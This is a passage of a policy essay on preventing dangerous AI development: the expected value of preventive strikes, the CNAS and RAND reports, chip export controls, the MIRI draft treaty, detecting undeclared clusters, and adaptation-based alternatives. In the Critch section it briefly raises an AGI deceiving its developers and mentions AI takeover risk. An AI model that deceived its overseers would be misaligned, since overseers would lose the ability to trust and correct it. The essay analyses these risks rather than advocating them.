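The inequality needs another term if an attack can create the danger it aims to prevent. Suppose that attacking a harmless project gives it a probability r of becoming a dangerous one that the enforcer cannot find. The expected value of acting is then

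q × s × D − (1 − q) × r × D − K

With the early figures from the first table, the attack does more harm than good if r is above about 4 per cent, even if it costs nothing. With the midway figures, the threshold is 13 per cent. The threshold is lower for early attacks because more of their targets are harmless to begin with.

A bombed AI company might respond as Iraq did. It would still have its engineers, and its government would have a new reason to fund them and hide their work. It would also need thousands of chips, which are hard to replace and hard to hide. But Iraq's secret enrichment programme needed large plants too, and foreign intelligence missed much of it until after the 1991 war. Inspectors then spent years finding and dismantling what remained, and the defeated government could not keep them out. An enforcer could not expect that kind of access to a major power.

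### What makes a preventive attack more likely

Governments will not necessarily attack when the inequality favours it, because their leaders act on beliefs that may be wrong. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of their study, Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that would influence whether governments attack over AI: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

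These correspond roughly to D, s, K and q. The main difference is what counts as harm. An enforcer in Yudkowsky's argument fears a catastrophe for everyone, whereas a state in the RAND study fears that a rival will become strong enough to threaten or coerce it. An AI project that poses no risk of catastrophe can therefore still provoke an attack if it would give its owner that kind of power over other states.

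In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) quotes the study's main finding that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks government advisers therefore face a dilemma. If they explain how powerful AI may become, they make leaders more willing to attack, but if they keep quiet, they leave leaders unprepared. He also infers that slower economic and military adoption of AI would lower the risk, because states would feel they had time to catch up.

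Anyone who argues that the window for preemption is closing faces the same problem. The argument implies that the change will be fast and that leaders may never get another chance, and Burdette and Demelash associate both beliefs with attack. A government that hears this warning may strike a rival it merely dislikes.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the apparent development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

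Bypassing procedures would shorten the six months or so that a government might otherwise need. But officials also use those procedures to question the evidence, so a faster decision is more likely to rest on a wrong estimate of q. Participants in the exercises risked no retaliation when they made their recommendations, and leaders facing a real nuclear power might be far more cautious.

Burdette and Demelash suggest reducing the risk of attack by dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones, much as Frelinger and Mueller do. This lowers s and raises K, so a rival that does the calculation is less likely to attack. The same measures would protect a project that really is dangerous equally well.

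### What the CNAS report recommends

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it is coming, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

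Stokes makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb data centres. The closest to preemption is for the United States to conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, opening diplomatic channels with China and allies, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

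According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. He also notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian account, *Съветник на Обама*, he warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

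Press coverage presented the option as a proposal. According to TechRadar's headline, Stokes told the United States to bomb China. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the strikes a "recommendation" that critics widely consider reckless. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, calls talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that such ideas could become official policy when think-tank staff take government jobs.

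These accounts overstate what Stokes recommends, but they have some basis. At an event after publication, he said that agencies including the Department of Defense should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This is sensible preparation if a government might have to decide quickly, because officials would have to settle in advance what counts as evidence. Global Times sees it as an attempt to keep the most dangerous option open. If Chinese officials agree, the planning itself makes conflict seem more inevitable, which is one of the things Burdette and Demelash expect to lead to an attack.

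Some of Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for a strike. He argues in CNAS's report that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research the way it guides Silicon Valley's. Both points reduce the expected harm from leaving a Chinese project alone. He adds that AGI may arrive without any distinct or observable moment. If so, a government planning to strike just before it arrives would not know when to act.

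TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. It might be, judging by the inequality alone. A Chinese planner who fears American dominance can put the same kinds of estimate into it, and American projects are further ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scheme of mutual sabotage in which this symmetry is supposed to restrain both countries, but without agreed limits it gives each a reason to attack first.

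### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to AI companies even planning to shut down other projects. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepts that unsafe AGI could cause extinction and that one of these projects will probably build it if the world lets them continue. But he denies that the first company to build a safe AGI should therefore use it to shut the others down.

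A company that intends to do this, he argues, does damage years before it can act. Other companies learn of the plan when staff change jobs, and they race harder and take more risks because they fear for their property and even their safety. Inside the company, people come to distrust colleagues who might not go along with the plan, and if the company gains a powerful system, everyone feels pressure to use it before a rival can respond. The AGI might also be deceiving its developers, which would make it very dangerous to start by having it attack other people's hardware worldwide.

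Critch thinks the argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that the company must do everything itself. Long before AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan to use them.

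One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered the outsiders but given up hope of persuading them, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview was the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind, but Z.ai still published the weights of a comparable model a few months later.

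## Slowing the spread so that enforcement stays possible

Critch wanted outsiders to regulate AI before anyone had a reason to attack it. The main proposals for this try to limit how many developers can build dangerous systems. If only a handful of companies can, a government can watch them all, wait for better evidence, and then stop one by getting a court order or blocking a shipment of chips.

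A capability can spread through training, publication or theft, so a policy that slows only one of these may achieve nothing. For example, chip controls that delay training do not help a government once someone has published the weights of an equivalent model.

| Lever | What it slows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Training of new models | Smuggling, rented chips abroad, domestic production, better algorithms |
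| Security for weights | Theft | A determined state or a disloyal employee gets through |
| Secrecy about algorithms | The fall in training costs | Staff change jobs, and others make the same discoveries |
| Limits on open release | Free copies for everyone | One capable developer ignores them |
| Tracking of large clusters | Hidden projects | Dangerous training comes to need only a small cluster |

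### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it relaxed the rules in 2026. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. In January the Commerce Department began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that Nvidia could not ship more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers.

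Few of the chips arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries even though Washington had licensed more buyers. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this stock has nearly six times the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

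On 16 November the US government moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia said the next day, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping the H200 and related chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

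These events make it hard to measure what the American controls have achieved. According to Epoch AI data cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or less than 6 per cent. The controls probably explain much of this small share, but in 2026 China also turned away chips it could have bought, because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology.

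Smuggling weakens the controls by an uncertain amount. In a 2025 report for CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is right and most of the chips were about as fast as an H100, the chips smuggled that year had more computing capacity than Horinger. Officials can also weaken the controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of the export-control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

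James writes that Chinese-made chips now dominate the Chinese market. This is compatible with Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's future output, because a company can dominate a market that is short of chips without making many. But a growing Chinese industry would make enforcement much harder. If projects can buy from either of two suppliers, an enforcer with a 0.9 chance of cutting off each one has only a 0.81 chance of cutting off both. One supplier would also be in China, where the United States has no authority.

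Controls on chipmaking machines should last longer than controls on chips. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can keep making chips for much longer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so a buyer it refuses has no other supplier until someone else learns to build an equivalent.

Chip controls have probably limited the size of Chinese training runs, but China's open-weight models are still no more than a few months behind American ones in hacking. For dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, the controls therefore don't block the quickest way for that ability to spread, which is through open-weight models.

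### Nonproliferation in Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve mutual sabotage for the great powers. They propose denying dangerous AI to terrorists and small hostile states, which may not respond to threats.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, and it could switch itself off in the wrong country. It could need regular authorisation to keep running, or be blocked from connecting to chips that are not on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues say that these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

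They deliberately set a modest standard for protecting weights, with security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, because they consider it implausible to stop a superpower. A double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, they say, and removing them would send their skills abroad. Limited security also fits the rest of their strategy, which depends on rivals being able to get into laboratories. But each state that steals a model has to protect its own copy, and terrorists can target whichever state guards its copy least carefully.

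They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Governments could find this easier to accept than a general limit on open models because it covers so few of them. The hard part is deciding when a model is that capable. A model that outperforms experts at some biology tasks may still fall well short of an expert virologist, so a developer could plausibly claim that its model was below the threshold while a government disagreed. The two would need to agree on a test before the next release.

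### The MIRI draft agreement

A team at MIRI has drafted a much stricter scheme. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which might take decades. The draft contains these limits:

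| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

The ban on large training runs would cover models that companies already give away, such as Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they want a margin for better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten list three looser draft agreements, one that would prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^27.

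Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move them into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could keep using chips under supervision, but the coalition would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would give them a reason to join.

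The agreement would still depend on coercion. If a country defied it, the members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means. But the monitoring would make force easier to use and less often necessary, because the chips would be in known buildings and a project that lost them could not buy more.

The draft is weakest against the two countries that would run it. Its Executive Council acts by consensus and must approve any surprise inspection of an undeclared site, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection of their own suspected sites. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to keep spying on each other, and the draft forbids them to interfere with each other's surveillance satellites. Spying might reveal a violation, but the suspected country could still veto the inspection.

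The draft also leaves existing open models in use. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can recall the published ones. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.5 would fit easily on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which has 1,280 GB of memory, but Kimi K3 would not, because it needs about 1,400 GB. They warn that once running a trained model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training, which is far more intrusive. This is one reason they want an agreement soon.

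### Why the limits have to fall

A limit on training compute is a rough substitute for a limit on capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls such limits an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. As algorithms improve, the models that can be trained within the limit become more capable each year, so regulators who want to hold capability constant have to keep lowering the limit.

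Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, while Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10. The table starts from the draft's limits and lowers them at each rate.

| Years after the agreement | Training limit, falling 3× a year (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) | Training limit, falling 10× a year (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) |
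|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 10^23 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 10^22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 10^21 | 0.016 |

Inspectors would have to monitor single chips within three years at the slower rate, or within two at the faster rate. After that, they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

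They therefore want to restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques, and governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. If this slowed improvements in training efficiency to a factor of 1.2 per year, the cluster limit would take about 15 years to fall from 16 chips to one.

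Such a ban might work on large companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. But tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic skills in the field. A small group with ordinary computers might still find something important. According to the study the draft relies on, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate.

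American law offers a doubtful precedent. Since 1946 the government has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

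### Finding undeclared clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which parts of an agreement would fail first as the limits fell. They divide enforcement into supervising chips in declared facilities, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips.

They expect supervision to remain fairly effective, because inspectors monitor each chip and can cut the power to a whole building. Tracking new chips should also remain possible for years, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

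Undeclared clusters are a bigger problem. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better. But even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site. They estimate that around a million chips have no known owner.

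The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach two of the proposed limits, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites could be very useful for enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because any site small enough to escape them would be too slow to reach it. They would be little help with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in under two weeks. MIRI's lower limit leaves a larger safety margin, but enforcing it requires a nearly complete inventory of the world's chips. The looser limits are easier to enforce today, but they assume that models trained with up to 10^27 FLOP are safe. Some of GLM-5.3's Chinese rivals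 already worry governments, and they were trained with far less compute than that.

### Training across distant sites

Cluster limits work best if a large training run has to happen in one place. Normally it does, because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data as they adjust the model's weights, and links inside a building are much faster than the internet. Critics object that developers are learning to train models without those fast links.

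In *DiLoCo* (2023), a Google DeepMind team split the training of small language models, of up to 400 million parameters, among eight groups of chips. The models performed as well as ones trained in the usual way, although the groups exchanged 500 times less data. The following year the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents. According to its technical report, the servers spent 83 to 96 per cent of their time computing and the rest waiting for one another.

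Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is six times the level at which the MIRI draft requires inspectors but only about a hundredth of what Kimi K2.5 took. The figure for lost time may also understate how much is lost by splitting the training across sites, because it does not measure whether each calculation improved the model as much as it would have in a single data centre. Larger models are harder to split, since each site must hold more of the model and send larger updates.

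Big companies already divide training between data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several. But these were large buildings with fast private connections, so an enforcer could still find them.

Scher and colleagues' draft accounts for projects that spread their chips across many sites. It counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, and it prohibits research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Tracking chips from the factory also helps, because a project has to obtain chips before it can spread them out. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 16,000 H100s for two years, even with no loss of efficiency. Dividing them into groups of 16 would take 1,000 sites, and each additional site would mean more purchases to explain and more people who might report the project.

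Dispersed training is therefore a weak objection to limits on the largest runs in the next few years. It is a much stronger objection to limits of 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP, which an agreement would have to enforce as algorithms improve.

### A joint American and Chinese policy of denial

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If the same held for dangerous open-weight models, and both governments kept their companies from publishing any, an equivalent open-weight model would appear after about 24 months, rather than the 4 to 7 months that AISI's lags imply. A government that needed six months to decide and act would then have about 18 months to spare, instead of at most one.

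The United States and China have some reason to cooperate, since a pandemic started by terrorists would threaten both. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the situation to the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union to keep it from reaching anyone else. They think China may start tracking its AI chips if the United States tracks its own. China's draft ban on exporting AI tools for serious cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's new conditions for releasing weights, suggest that some people in China already want limits for their own reasons.

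Their diplomacy is far from this. In September 2026 Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing AI incidents. A channel could reduce the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but it does not oblige either side to withhold a model or help stop a project in a third country.

Relations over chips have since worsened. After the American rules of 16 November, China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). This was three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The United States is asking China to help keep dangerous AI from others while treating China as the main country to keep it from. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a register of their chips would help Washington choose targets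 for sanctions or sabotage.

A narrow agreement looks more achievable than the MIRI draft. For example, the two governments could agree on tests of whether a model helps people develop biological weapons, and forbid their companies to publish the weights of any model that fails. Neither government would have to open its laboratories or stop using the model itself, and each could check compliance by looking at what the other's companies had published. Such an agreement would not address theft or a race between the two countries.

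### Whether AI can follow the nuclear model

All these plans borrow from nuclear nonproliferation. In AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and export controls increase the reward for doing so. In their view, controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and the country must decide how to use it. They would govern AI through international standards bodies like the one for civil aviation, and through the agencies that already regulate medicines, banks and weapons.

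Kahn and Horowitz also suggest that open models could reduce the demand for controlled chips. If a model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for most businesses and armies, few governments will need a large stock of the best chips, and a cartel that controls those chips will have little power over anyone else.

Their criticism applies more to capabilities that a small cluster can train or a published model already has than to the largest models, which still need chips from a few suppliers. Standards bodies rely on members who mostly want to comply, and could do little about a government or company determined to build something dangerous.

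Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four failures in more than fifty years is a good result for nuclear weapons, because other states can deter each new nuclear power. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed completely.

Other critics worry about what happens if control succeeds. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models to a few companies and governments would give those few enormous power over everyone else. He also expected the restrictions to make people compete harder to be among the few.

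Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This is a reasonable defence of their own plan, under which nobody would have such a system, not even the United States or China. It is less convincing as a defence of Hendrycks and colleagues' approach, which would let the great powers keep capable AI and deny it to those they consider dangerous. Under either plan, two governments would decide what everyone else may build. Other countries would get a vote on the MIRI draft's Executive Council only if the United States and China both agreed to admit them.

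## The case for giving up on preemption

To keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, governments would have to tighten their limits every year, and they would soon be inspecting home computers. Several writers conclude that governments should put most of their effort into making the spread of dangerous capabilities less harmful. They mainly argue against nonproliferation, and most say little about air strikes. But their argument also applies to preemption, because a government would need force to impose nonproliferation on anyone who refused to comply.

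### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, that terrorists would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. She disputes only that strict, indefinite nonproliferation is the answer.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Governments could at first track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. She thinks AI is similar, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

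Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could help power grid and water system operators improve their security, and get the best models into defensive software before attackers have similar ones. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and build systems that detect outbreaks early. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

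Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models, which Toner supports, and by improving forecasts so that the buffer starts earlier. If open models trail the leading models by 4 to 7 months, and testing gives a year's warning before the first dangerous model appears, defenders have 16 to 19 months to prepare.

One of these buffers may already have ended. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had begun, because OpenAI had said that its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, was close to providing such help. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which SaferAI found to be only a few months behind the leading closed models in biology. If GLM-5.2 gives novices the same help, the buffer lasted 16 months at most.

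Preparation has a large advantage over preemption because it still helps when it comes late. An enforcer that is ready a month after a developer publishes the weights is too late to stop them from spreading, but a hospital that secures its network a month late is exposed for that month and much safer afterwards. If securing the hospitals takes 18 months and the buffer lasts six, they are exposed for a year, and starting six months sooner would halve the exposure.

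Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. She is pessimistic about society's chances of coping if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. She excludes from her argument the danger of AI systems taking control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

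She sometimes disagrees with supporters of nonproliferation less than it seems. When she presses them, many turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, and to worry about AI takeover at least as much as about terrorists. She thinks they would be more credible if they said so, because a permanent regime against misuse sounds unworkable and authoritarian.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to work out what to prepare by breaking harm from AI into a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the use succeeds, it causes an initial harm, such as a computer break-in, and then a wider impact, such as deaths or economic losses.

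Preemption and nonproliferation aim to limit the development and spread of a capability. Adaptation takes both as given and aims to reduce the harm that follows. Bernardi and colleagues call a measure avoidance if it makes harmful use less likely, defence if it makes the initial harm less likely once someone tries, and remedy if it reduces the impact after the initial harm.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the target is an electricity grid. For avoidance, governments can agree to help each other prosecute attackers and get better at noticing intruders before they strike. For defence, grid operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software and warn each other about attacks. For remedy, hospitals can install backup generators, and engineers can practise restarting the grid.

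The table gives invented figures for a country where 100 groups a year would attack the grid if nobody had prepared. Avoidance deters half of them, defence stops four-fifths of the attacks that go ahead, and remedy cuts each blackout from ten days to two.

| Measures in place | Attacks | Blackouts | Days per blackout | Total days of blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
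| Avoidance | 50 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Avoidance and defence | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Avoidance, defence and remedy | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

None of these measures is especially good by itself, but together they remove 98 per cent of the harm. A government that only denied access would have to keep the model from 98 of the 100 groups to do as well. The measures also work against attackers who use an already public model or no AI at all.

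Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI rather than replace them, but they expect the controls to become less practical as more organisations build AI. They note that four years after GPT-3 appeared, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 used.

But adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. To adapt to AI, governments would have to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work, sometimes within months. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become permanent if nobody stops them early.

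### The argument from extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worry more about what enforcement would do to government. Their essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who suggested that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell.

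Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to a harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An air strike on a data centre, ordered by a president on the basis of a forecast, would have all three. A licensing law for large training runs would have the first two, and prosecuting a hacker under existing law would have none.

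Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Like Kahn and Horowitz, they think AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. A government determined to stop the spread would therefore have to keep adding controls. It might begin by testing models before release, then require licences, ban open weights, and restrict what researchers can publish or where they can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop.

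A government could still restrict frontier training for some time by limiting the chip supply, without controlling what every researcher does. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, but doubt that the controls do much to prevent misuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that society can adapt comes from computer security. For years, automated tools, many of them free, have been able to find software flaws on a scale that no human could match. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. The early internet was much less secure, and they recall that 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. They also accept that AI could again give attackers the advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

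The precedent is only partly reassuring. The older tools find flaws, but a skilled person usually has to turn a flaw into an attack. GLM-5.3 can do some of that second step too, so it may help unskilled attackers more than the older tools did.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation of why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, and the US government is not good at this. Ordering a company to withhold a model takes only the executive branch. Such an order is also morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk, whereas much of the cost of resilience would fall on hospitals and taxpayers, who did nothing to create it.

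Some investment in resilience makes sense even for people who want strict controls. A supporter of preemption could object that a government too slow to stop a project in time may also be too slow to prepare for it, but the two failures have different consequences. If a government relies entirely on nonproliferation, a single discovery that makes training much cheaper could expose an unprepared society all at once. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes both resilience and methods for verifying international agreements.

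### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea of resilience to the rivalry between states. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would aim to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It would protect its AI industry, develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its rivals, and keep as many options open as possible for after AGI arrives.

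Giving up on preemption makes sense only if a country can survive a rival building AGI first. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could. He doubts that AGI could make a state confident of destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never test the plan in real conditions, and the defender could move its missiles, use decoys and disconnect its weapons from any network. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port. Delaney likewise thinks that an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces before the rival noticed.

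If they are right, the loser of the race could still deter an invasion, and a strike on the winner's project would prevent much less harm than its supporters think. Fearon concludes that the United States has less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China will reach AGI first. In his chapter of the same collection, Mueller advises the leading state not to alarm its rival by exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He recognises, though, that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate this to investors.

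Resilience could also change a rival's incentives. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins by modelling the rivalry between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Suppose that successful sabotage gains the attacker 10 points and that any attempt loses it 3, mostly through retaliation. With a 50 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 2 points on average. If the target's owner reduces that chance to 20 per cent, an attempt is worth −1, so a rational attacker leaves the project alone.

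That works for attacks that are expensive to attempt. Mueller observes that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, so a low chance of success would not deter them. If a covert cyberattack costs 0.1, it is worth trying even with a 2 per cent chance. He also notes that protecting some parts of an AI industry may achieve little if an adversary can attack the rest. He therefore recommends getting better at identifying who is behind covert attacks, since a state that expects to be caught has to consider retaliation.

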